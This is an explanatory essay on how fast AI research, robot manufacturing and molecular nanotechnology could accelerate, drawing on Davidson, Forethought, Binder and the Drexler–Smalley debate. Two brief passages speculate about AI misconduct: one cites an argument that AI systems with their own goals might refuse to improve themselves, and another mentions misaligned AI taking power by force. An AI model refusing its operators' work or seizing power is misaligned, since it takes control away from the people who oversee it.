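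Since then, the technology has developed more as Christiano expected. AI that moderately helps researchers has arrived before AI that can replace them, and it already brings in large revenues. There has been much less warning in the economic figures. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

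### Davidson's estimates

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to different speeds of AI takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. He assumed that AI would reach the second point by 2100. He also gave estimates for AI research tasks alone.

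| Length of takeoff | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% | No estimate |
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

The takeoff in AI research looks slower than the takeoff in the wider economy because it is measured from an earlier point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other fields. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would already be faster.

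Davidson's estimates depend mainly on how much harder full automation is than partial automation, and on how quickly AI is improving at the time. He measured both in effective computing, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective computing as partial automation. He thought effective computing for training would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years to close at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

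A three-month takeoff therefore requires a much smaller gap. Davidson thought such a gap possible, partly because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. By the usual rule for training AI, a model three times larger needs about ten times as much computing. If the whole gap is tenfold, growth of a hundredfold a year would close it in six months. At that rate, the gap would have to be only about threefold to close in three months.

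Partial automation might also be a poor guide to full automation. Davidson noted that machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people worked on farms, without coming close to doing the rest. AI could use its memory and speed to do a fifth of today's tasks and still be far from doing those that need other strengths.

Davidson said his probabilities were still changing, and that the one for three months was especially unreliable. They depended on a guess about how much computing it would take to train an AI able to do everything. When he made that requirement 100,000 times smaller, the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25 to about 40 per cent.

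### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Three years later, there is far more evidence about AI doing AI research, though much of it comes from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling roughly every four months. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other results:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
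- When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time. Models released in 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since writing more code isn't a goal in itself. OpenAI's hundredfold increase started from an unknown but probably small share. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but choosing well between possible next steps is only part of a researcher's job.

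Surveys give a more direct estimate of how much faster people work with AI. Anthropic's staff put the gain at about fourfold, and METR's survey of technical workers found between 1.4-fold and twofold. People sometimes misjudge this. A METR experiment found that early-2025 AI made experienced programmers less productive. Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows for such problems and estimates that AI roughly doubles coding speed. He considers 1.04-fold about the lowest plausible figure.

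When coding gets faster, research speeds up by less, because the other work takes as long as before. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes four times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times faster.

Cunningham and colleagues used these surveys to check whether the loop has crossed the threshold. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Past models suggest that doubling effective computing adds about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

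Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. If AI gave engineers no help when 3.7 Sonnet was released and made them four times as productive by the release of Opus 4.8, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean about 4 per cent per point. Either rate puts the loop below the threshold.

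Even if feedback stays below the threshold for runaway acceleration, AI could eventually more than double the pace of software progress. At 9 per cent per point, a 10 per cent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of 5.6 per cent, then 3.2 per cent, and so on. The total approaches 23 per cent.

The 9 per cent is an average, and the latest figure could be much higher. According to the AI Futures Project, the gain reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. If the surveys are even roughly comparable, most of the increase came at the end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback appears to be strengthening, and two of them write in their METR note that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Their calculation is evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but it is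 of little use for predicting the next year.

An acceleration should also show up in the abilities of new models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence after the release of Mythos and judged it too early to tell whether one had begun. Mythos might be ahead of the trend, especially at long tasks it does on its own, but it is a single model. Its results could also be explained by an unusually large increase in training computing, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

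### What forecasters expect now

Recent forecasters have mostly asked when AI will take over AI research, or whether progress will speed up, and have not directly updated Davidson's table. In an August 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent.

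Some people who follow the field closely now expect much faster change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the same date at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent before. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

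These forecasts could easily change again. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people in general ability by 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. The recent predictions have more evidence behind them, but Clark and Redwood forecast only when AI will be able to do the research. Even if they are right, an explosion would not follow unless the returns to research were high enough and there was enough computing power.

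### Getting better at AI research and at everything else

An AI that was superb at improving software might still be ordinary at many other tasks. AI is improving fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, which include many problems in AI research. Redwood Research, for example, forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided that they are easy to check and don't need many new ideas.

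Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which feed back into AI research, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones improved at their usual pace. This might produce a burst of new mathematics and software but slow progress in less orderly fields.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that this is the likely outcome. Nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. In many cases, nobody has recorded it. Simulations would not help much, because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. If this is right, AI would have to work in hospitals, law firms and factories before it could surpass the people there, and learning would take as long as deployment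 did.

The best counterargument is that people learn new jobs from very little data. An AI that discovered how to learn as efficiently could suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress, and automated AI researchers would be looking for better ways to learn. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a spillover possible. But even an efficient learner can't use information that doesn't exist yet, so the AI would still have to spend some time in the world collecting it.

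AI systems might have reasons not to improve themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI with its own goals could not be sure that a more capable successor would share them, which is the same problem people face now with AI. This could delay an intelligence explosion if the systems understood the danger and were free to refuse. The argument gives less reason to expect a delay from systems that simply do the research their owners ask for.

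Planning decisions and local politics can also slow AI's self-improvement, because it depends on data centres. Opposition from residents helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But companies can move some of the computing elsewhere, and they can improve software without planning permission, so local opposition is more likely to delay an acceleration than prevent one.

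Davidson expected AI's effects on society to lag well behind its abilities. He thought AI might take only about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. But he guessed that people would take about ten years to go from using it for 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and caution about handing over decisions. He made an exception for AI systems that didn't share human goals, because they wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them if they became able to take power by force.

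## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Even an AI that could do any job would need robots for physical work. A robot needs metal, motors and batteries, a factory to assemble them, and a power station to keep it running. Producing all of this takes time, so the supply of goods would lag behind the supply of machine intelligence.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines a feedback loop that could shorten the lag. In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more automated factories, so physical production accelerates. The loop is complete once a network of mines, power stations and factories can make all its own machines without human workers, even if no single robot can copy itself.

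Davidson and Hadshar expect this loop to start later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Companies have far less data on physical tasks than on office work. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, but robot technology may take one to four years. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can also run millions of copies at once, but making millions of a perfected robot would take years.

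### Better-directed human workers

Before capable robots are common, AI could direct people. Workers could carry phones or cameras, and AI could use the recordings to advise them on the spot and to reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly tenfold

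The best workers in a firm produce about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms about three times as much as the average firm. The last factor assumes that many office workers take manual jobs once AI can do their old ones.

An estimate of tenfold is probably too high. The best firms presumably employ many of the best workers, so the multiplication counts some of the same advantage twice. They may also own better equipment, which good advice can't replace. Most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so the number of manual workers could hardly double, and any newcomers would need tools and materials. A twofold or threefold gain would still be enormous, and it could come quickly because it needs few new machines. But it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

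### Two estimates of the doubling time

The number of robots worldwide most recently doubled in six years, and it could keep growing. Forethought estimates how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One method compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

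A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year could, in principle, pay for a second factory in a year. Forethought cites US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, when American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

The paper gives both sums in billions, which must be a mistake. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, uses the Bureau's accounts to put all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The printed figure would give manufacturers only about a five-thousandth of that, which is surely too little. The mistake doesn't affect the doubling time, which depends only on the ratio of the two sums.

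Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimated doubling time. The calculation also ignores wages, which are roughly half the cost of making new capital, but Forethought thinks automated factories would more than make up for this by running day and night. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. One weakness of the method is that it treats everything manufacturers make as if it could be used to build factories, when much of it is food, medicine and clothing.

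The other method treats a robot as a worker who has to earn back the cost of its own construction:

doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours at twice the average productivity, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

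A doubling time of five months is too short, because today's price is for robots made in an existing factory. Suppose manufacturers normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots is to double every year, each new factory has to pay for itself in one year, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. If the number doubles every two years, that cost rises only fivefold, and each robot earns nearly five times its original price in that time, so the expansion roughly breaks even. Building faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would leave only weeks for construction.

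These corrections lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. If half the cost of a robot currently pays for human thinking, such as design and management, and cheap AI labour removed that cost, the doubling time would halve to about a year or less.

Forethought trusts this second calculation less than the first. In its appendix, it also gives two arguments for an initial doubling time of about one year but ends by estimating "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was strong, so one year is ambitious but not unrealistic.

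### The rest of the economy

Factories depend on mines, railways and power lines, which have to grow with them. Binder accounts for these with input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. In an economy with only one product, the fastest possible growth rate would be:

growth rate = (1 − materials used up − wear and tear) / capital needed

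If each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, 50 cents is left to invest in more equipment. If $1 of equipment produces $1 of output a year, output can grow at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year and double in about 1.4 years.

Binder solved the same problem for about 400 industries at once, assuming that computers and $30,000 robots replaced all workers. After allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, he found a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants ran at the levels expected in a national emergency, and nine months if they ran nonstop. If people consumed a plausible share of the output instead of reinvesting it, the doubling times rose to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

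Such an economy would make mostly machinery, metals and buildings, whereas the American economy now makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long the switch would take. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start small. Electricity output would grow more slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. If the country saved half its income and new equipment took six months to come into use, electricity output would double in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3. Dismantling existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and houses contain little that is useful for building heavy industry.

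This estimate assumes full automation, with robots and AI able to do every job. It is also a best case, in which a planner always directs investment to where it most increases growth.

Minerals would slow growth less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Copper would be the hardest major mineral to supply. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now, and Binder estimates that it would fall to about 0.15 per cent in an economy ten times as large. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them may take a hundred times as much energy or more. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

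Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Burning coal on that scale instead would be disastrous for the climate. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that using solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

### Robot production and construction today

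*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Few of these robots do useful work, and most buyers want them for research or publicity, so the trend may not last. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 in 2025 and was doubling every eight years.

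Suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, but Denain and Rivière found that a shortage of one type of gear would soon limit production. These gears, called reducers, trade a motor's speed for the force a humanoid's main joints need to lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of one common type a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so present output would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, with none left for other uses. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and suppliers could plausibly increase output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030.

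Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, but a comparable project outside China usually takes two years or more. American firms can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Denain and Rivière conclude that three years after such a breakthrough, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million a year would be only about one new robot for every 800 people. The Second World War offers precedents for both rapid growth and delay. American fighter production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling, but the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime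 urgency.

This forecast assumes that people manage the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots, so it is a better guide to the first few years than to later ones. If AI managers found a way to use fewer reducers, for example, the early limit would matter less.

The robots' AI also needs data centres. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and calculates that one server could replace more than a hundred workers. On those figures, computing would be a small part of the economy's capital. But the calculation relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. A commenter on the article argued that advanced chip production has such long lead times that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder doubted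 this but had not studied chips in detail.

Permits are harder to put into a model. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a summary of an interview with Binder, claims roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. American data include the cost of complying with today's rules but can't account for the effect of a permit that is never granted. Residents who already fight data centres would also have far more to object to if industry doubled every year.

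Binder replies that if one place refused construction, the builders would go elsewhere. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the output, and could use it to make weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that every government would refuse for decades, but much weaker evidence that any of them could clear the land, connect the power and settle the lawsuits in a few months.

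### If each doubling comes sooner

The number of robots might take a year to double at first, and then less time. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and if robots become twice as easy to build, their growth rate doubles. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Its figure for the whole economy is three doublings, but of research spending rather than units produced.

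| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| It never halves | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The tenth takes about six and a half weeks. By then growth would be close to overnight speed, but people would have watched it for more than five years. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the thousandfold increase from ten doublings would bring the total to about 100 million.

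The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since it implies infinitely many robots after six years. To estimate a limit, Forethought looked at animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is too favourable to robots, because flies eat ready-made food, while factories have to extract their materials from rock. Forethought also extended its cost trends until robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The resulting doubling times ranged from a few days to less than a second, and the shortest are so implausible that they suggest the trends don't hold that far.

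Energy sets a firmer limit. A solar panel can't supply the energy to make its replacement until it has collected that much, which takes today's panels about a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs much thinner panels that need to last only one year, because newer ones would soon outnumber them. Including storage and a long transmission line, his system generates the energy needed to build it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories and transport delays, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

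Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a kind of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet mass-produce. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder acknowledges that their production might grow more slowly. His result shows that energy alone needn't rule out doubling times of weeks, even without the molecular machines that Forethought expects as the last stage of an industrial explosion.

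## Molecular nanotechnology and the self-copying assembler

The molecular machines that Forethought places at the end of an industrial explosion are an idea from the 1980s, made famous by the American engineer Eric Drexler in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed a machine called an assembler, which would hold reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded. Following stored instructions, it could build almost any product with atomic precision, including another assembler. A network of robot factories needs mines and gear makers before it can copy itself, but an assembler's parts would be atoms, which don't have to be manufactured, so it would need only simple chemicals, energy and instructions.

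Living cells are evidence that something like a self-copying assembler can work. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins small molecules in the order they specify. Some bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes. Drexler expected engineers to start with machines made of protein, use them to build tougher ones, and eventually do without biological materials.

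### Why Drexler expected sudden change

Drexler thought building the first assembler would take years of well-funded research, and that the sudden change would come afterwards. Assemblers that copied themselves quickly could become abundant within days, and their owners could then reprogram them to build other things.

Scientists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, so engineers could design products for the assembler and test them in computer models before the machine existed. Drexler called this design-ahead. He thought competition made it almost certain, since no company or government would want to start designing only when a rival's assembler began work. Once an assembler worked, it could turn years of stored designs into hardware in a very short time.

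The last step in the argument is that the first state to succeed could copy its existing weapons in stronger materials and build new ones it had designed in advance. Drexler wrote that such a state could create a decisive military force "if not literally overnight, then at least with unprecedented speed".

Drexler used "overnight" to describe one country's arsenal, and he hedged even that claim. But a shift that large in the balance of power would transform the political order, even if assemblers had not yet reached any household.

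Design-ahead is the most doubtful step. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's later technical calculations were properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still spend much of their time working out why their programs fail. Drexler's answer was to leave wide margins for error and prepare alternative designs. That might be enough for a strong cable, but a weapon with billions of moving parts would probably need testing once someone could build it, and the tests could easily take months.

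### A copy every thousand seconds

Drexler based his estimate of copying speed on an assembler arm about a hundred atoms long. This is some fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and short arms can move much faster than long ones. For an arm that short, a million movements a second would be slow, like a human arm moving once a minute.

He reckoned that several arms, a reader for the instructions, some chemical processors and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he assumed a billion, and ignored the help of the extra arms:

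copying time = 1,000,000,000 atoms / 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double 36 times in that period, to 2^36, or about 69 billion.

A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10^−23 grams, so if those 69 billion machines were made of carbon, they would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams, far less than a grain of rice. About eight hours later, their total weight would reach a tonne. Drexler calculated that within two days they would outweigh the Earth, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

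The copies would run out of energy long before they outweighed the Earth. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, assumed in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) that replicators would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. At that rate, a kilogram of replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would need 100 kilowatts. The table applies that figure to Drexler's machine, using estimates of human energy use and sunlight from Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999).

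| Time since the first copy began | Total mass | Power needed to keep doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.4 milligrams | 0.14 watts |
| 18 hours | 1 tonne | 100 megawatts |
| 23 hours | 120,000 tonnes | As much as humanity used in 1998 |
| 27 hours | 1.75 billion tonnes | All the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| 29 hours | 1.1 trillion tonnes, equal to the carbon in all living things | Over 600 times that sunlight |

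The energy figure is uncertain, but it has little effect on the timing. Freitas and Merkle estimated in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that their own first, inefficient design would need roughly 40 to 150 times as much energy per kilogram. Machines of that design would reach each power limit only about two hours earlier.

Raw materials could slow the growth much more. The designs Freitas examined were about 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which he used to represent living things, is only about 0.2 per cent sulphur. Replicators that fed on living matter might therefore take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. At that rate, the first 36 doublings would take 17 days instead of ten hours. Engineers could presumably shorten this time by choosing a design that needed less sulphur.

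Energy would also limit replicators that ate the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". By Freitas's figures, an average square metre of land holds about 10 kilograms of living matter, which contains 2.3 kilograms of carbon but only about 100 megajoules of usable energy. That is enough energy to build one kilogram of replicators, so more than half the carbon would be left over. Sunlight could supply at most another 10 megajoules in a working day, enough for 100 grams more.

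Replicators would release most of the energy they used as heat. Freitas calculated that they would need around 20 months to consume the living world without warming the planet by more than about 4°C. Faster replicators would produce heat more quickly, so anyone watching for them could detect them sooner. McCluskey objected that replicators could kill plants and animals by cutting them into pieces, and leave the energy-hungry work of digesting them for later. That seems right, so the 20-month estimate applies only to complete conversion and doesn't guarantee that much warning. According to Drexler, though, nobody could make grey goo by accident, because it would have to be designed deliberately.

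Heat also limits how fast assemblers could build useful products. Drexler imagined a flat sheet of assembler arms building a solid slab. At a million atoms per second per arm, the slab would take more than a year to become a metre thick. Arms fast enough to do it in a day might overheat and destroy themselves. He proposed making small blocks in many places at once, where the heat could escape, and using larger machines to join them.

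### The dispute over chemistry

These calculations all assume that a machine can place molecules reliably. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought it couldn't. Freitas and Merkle quote his 2001 claim that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Smalley had two objections. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not detach.

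Drexler replied in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Nanotechnology* (2003), with an introduction by Rudy Baum. He said that he had never proposed such fingers, and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need them. An assembler would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, as they do in ordinary chemistry.

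Smalley then asked whether the assembler would contain enzymes. If so, it would have to work in water and couldn't make silicon, steel, copper or most other materials that modern technology uses. If not, Drexler would have to describe a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his machines would use no enzymes or water. Conveyors would deliver the molecules, and holding each one in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose something else to make.

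Smalley made his best point in his last letter, where he wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. By then the dispute had narrowed to the length of this list, which neither man could settle by argument. A short list might still be enough to build useful things from diamond, but an assembler that could build almost anything would need a long one. Smalley's claim that Drexler implicitly agreed with him was much weaker, because it rested on Drexler not having supplied a working strategy.

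The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises a different set of objections from the physicist Richard Jones. At this scale, surrounding molecules constantly shake a machine (Brownian motion), and surfaces cling strongly to each other. Liquids behave as though very thick, so a moving part stops almost as soon as the push ends. Jones accepted that Drexler's rigid machines broke no physical law, but he thought their supporters underestimated these problems. He preferred to borrow parts from biology, such as the motors inside cells, or to copy its design methods.

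A reply posted with *the hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that laboratory microscopes have been positioning atoms at room temperature for decades, despite the shaking that heat causes. This disproves any claim that heat makes atomic precision impossible. It is weaker evidence that a tiny arm could do the same, because the microscope's tip is attached to a large, rigid instrument. Heat also makes errors more common. In Freitas's example, a force sensor 10 nanometres across would be wrong 0.2 per cent of the time at about room temperature and 3 per cent at 500 kelvin. Faster machines produce more heat, so they would probably make more mistakes.

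Expert reviews did not settle whether Drexler's proposed machines were possible. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined his calculations in 2006, and in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) welcomed its report as a milestone. But according to Open Philanthropy, which reviewed the field in about 2015, the committee identified no specific technical flaw but didn't think anyone could reliably predict the machines' speed, error rate or range of products. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. However, its report covered the subject in parts of two pages and mainly discussed the older idea of free-moving assemblers.

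### From free-living machines to factories

Drexler had largely abandoned that idea by 1992, when he published the technical book *Nanosystems*. In a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he stressed the difference between the machines in his two books. He had come to think that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complicated and inefficient, and instead proposed a desktop factory with molecular machinery fixed in place inside it. A 10-kilogram factory would turn simple chemicals into 10 kilograms of products within hours, and the products could include parts for more factories.

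This change makes grey goo much less likely, since a desktop factory can't move through a forest and consume it. It does much less to rule out sudden growth. According to *Nanosystems*, such factories could double their number in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. At that rate, a single factory could become 134 million in a little over three days.

The factories would still need power. If they used as much energy per kilogram as Freitas's replicators, keeping 134 million of them doubling would take slightly more power than humanity used in 1998. After four more doublings, there would be about one for every household in the world, but they would need sixteen times as much power. The factories could print their own solar panels, but people would have to find space for the panels and connect them. Existing power stations could support an enormous arsenal, though, so the limit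 would affect Drexler's military argument much less than household use.

### Hanson's five scenarios

The dispute with Smalley was about whether assemblers are possible. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* considers what they would do to the economy if they were possible. It describes a series of increasingly radical cases, each adding an assumption to the one before.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Main economic effect |
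|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can place some atoms exactly | Better computers and sensors, perhaps tiny medical implants |
| General plants | Plants that make many products replace specialised ones | More variety and quicker changes of product |
| Local production | Small automated plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Labour and transport cost very little |
| Over-capacity | These plants are so cheap that they usually sit idle | Design, marketing and regulation become the main costs |
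| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first group to succeed may gain a large, sudden advantage |

Hanson considers the radical cases less likely but worth studying because their effects would be larger. Only self-reproduction could cause a sudden upheaval, and he argues that the result would also depend on how fast the plants copy themselves, how far ahead the leading group is, and whether it has good designs ready.

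The first two can be combined in a simple formula, as long as materials and power last:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose one country is a week ahead of its rival. If the number of plants doubles every year, as it might with the robot factories discussed earlier, the leader has about 1 per cent more of them. If it doubles every day, the leader has 128 times as many. If it doubles every 1,000 seconds, Drexler's figure, a week is long enough for more than 600 doublings, so the leader would reach the limits of its materials and power before its rival had started.

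Hanson's remaining condition is the production cost of molecular factories just before the breakthrough. The first self-copying factory would be a modest improvement if rivals could already make very good molecular factories cheaply on an assembly line, but a revolution if each one still cost billions.

Yudkowsky gave a good reason to expect the smoother case when he debated Hanson in 2008. A machine can make some of its own parts before it can make all of them. If it makes 90 per cent of its parts by value, its owner can build ten machines for what the parts for one used to cost, and at 99 per cent, a hundred. Costs would therefore fall a long way before anyone achieved full self-copying, and competitors might be only slightly behind. But the supply of the last 1 per cent, perhaps a computer chip, would still limit production until somebody worked out how to make that too. The growth rate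 could change sharply at that point even if costs had been falling smoothly.

### Why production depends on the rest of the world

Hanson doubts that anyone would build such an independent factory. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argues that futurists often imagine small, self-sufficient groups, although people have become rich by relying on specialists around the world, who make parts for one another and improve by working together. An isolated factory would become more capable over time, but so would factories that could buy from everyone else.

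Manufacturing is also only part of the economy, about 15 per cent of United States output by Hanson's estimate, with 5 per cent spent on manufacturing equipment. Precise control of atoms would directly reduce only the cost of the equipment. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single device would have to check quality, deal with waste and recover from its own errors without human help. Hanson thought this required artificial intelligence far beyond anything that existed at the time.

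Yudkowsky replied that molecular manufacturing might be an exception to the usual advantages of trade. A software company can't improve the chips it buys or lower the price of its electricity, so its progress depends on its suppliers. A factory that worked with atoms could find raw materials almost anywhere, and if it could make solar cells, it would have its own energy. Each improvement could then lead to others without depending on progress in the rest of the economy.

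He didn't think this settled the matter. A group with replicators would still need designs for weapons or some other way to govern, and its rivals would still have nuclear missiles. He thought it plausible that many countries could reach advanced nanotechnology together, but he worried mainly that the world would be less stable afterward. Today, a laboratory's discovery of a better battery takes years to affect an army. If every country could rebuild its weapons in minutes, the same discovery could cause an immediate crisis.

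Hanson's argument is strong for ordinary goods, because a household has little reason to give up cheap imports, but it is weaker for a government that wants a secret weapon and will pay a high price for it. The United States built its first atomic bombs even though they cost at least as much as TNT for the same explosive energy.

### What laboratories can do now

As of 2026, nobody has built a general assembler, but researchers have made considerable progress on three of the abilities Drexler thought one would need.

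Protein design has advanced furthest. In 1986 the best computer programs couldn't predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists despaired of designing new proteins soon. By 2006, according to Drexler, designing and making a new protein took weeks. In 2024 David Baker won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of natural proteins. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that stick to chosen targets, as well as some simple enzymes. But these are single parts, and most of them work only in water. Living cells, or machinery extracted from cells, usually have to make them. Researchers can't yet combine them into a machine that builds whatever its instructions describe.

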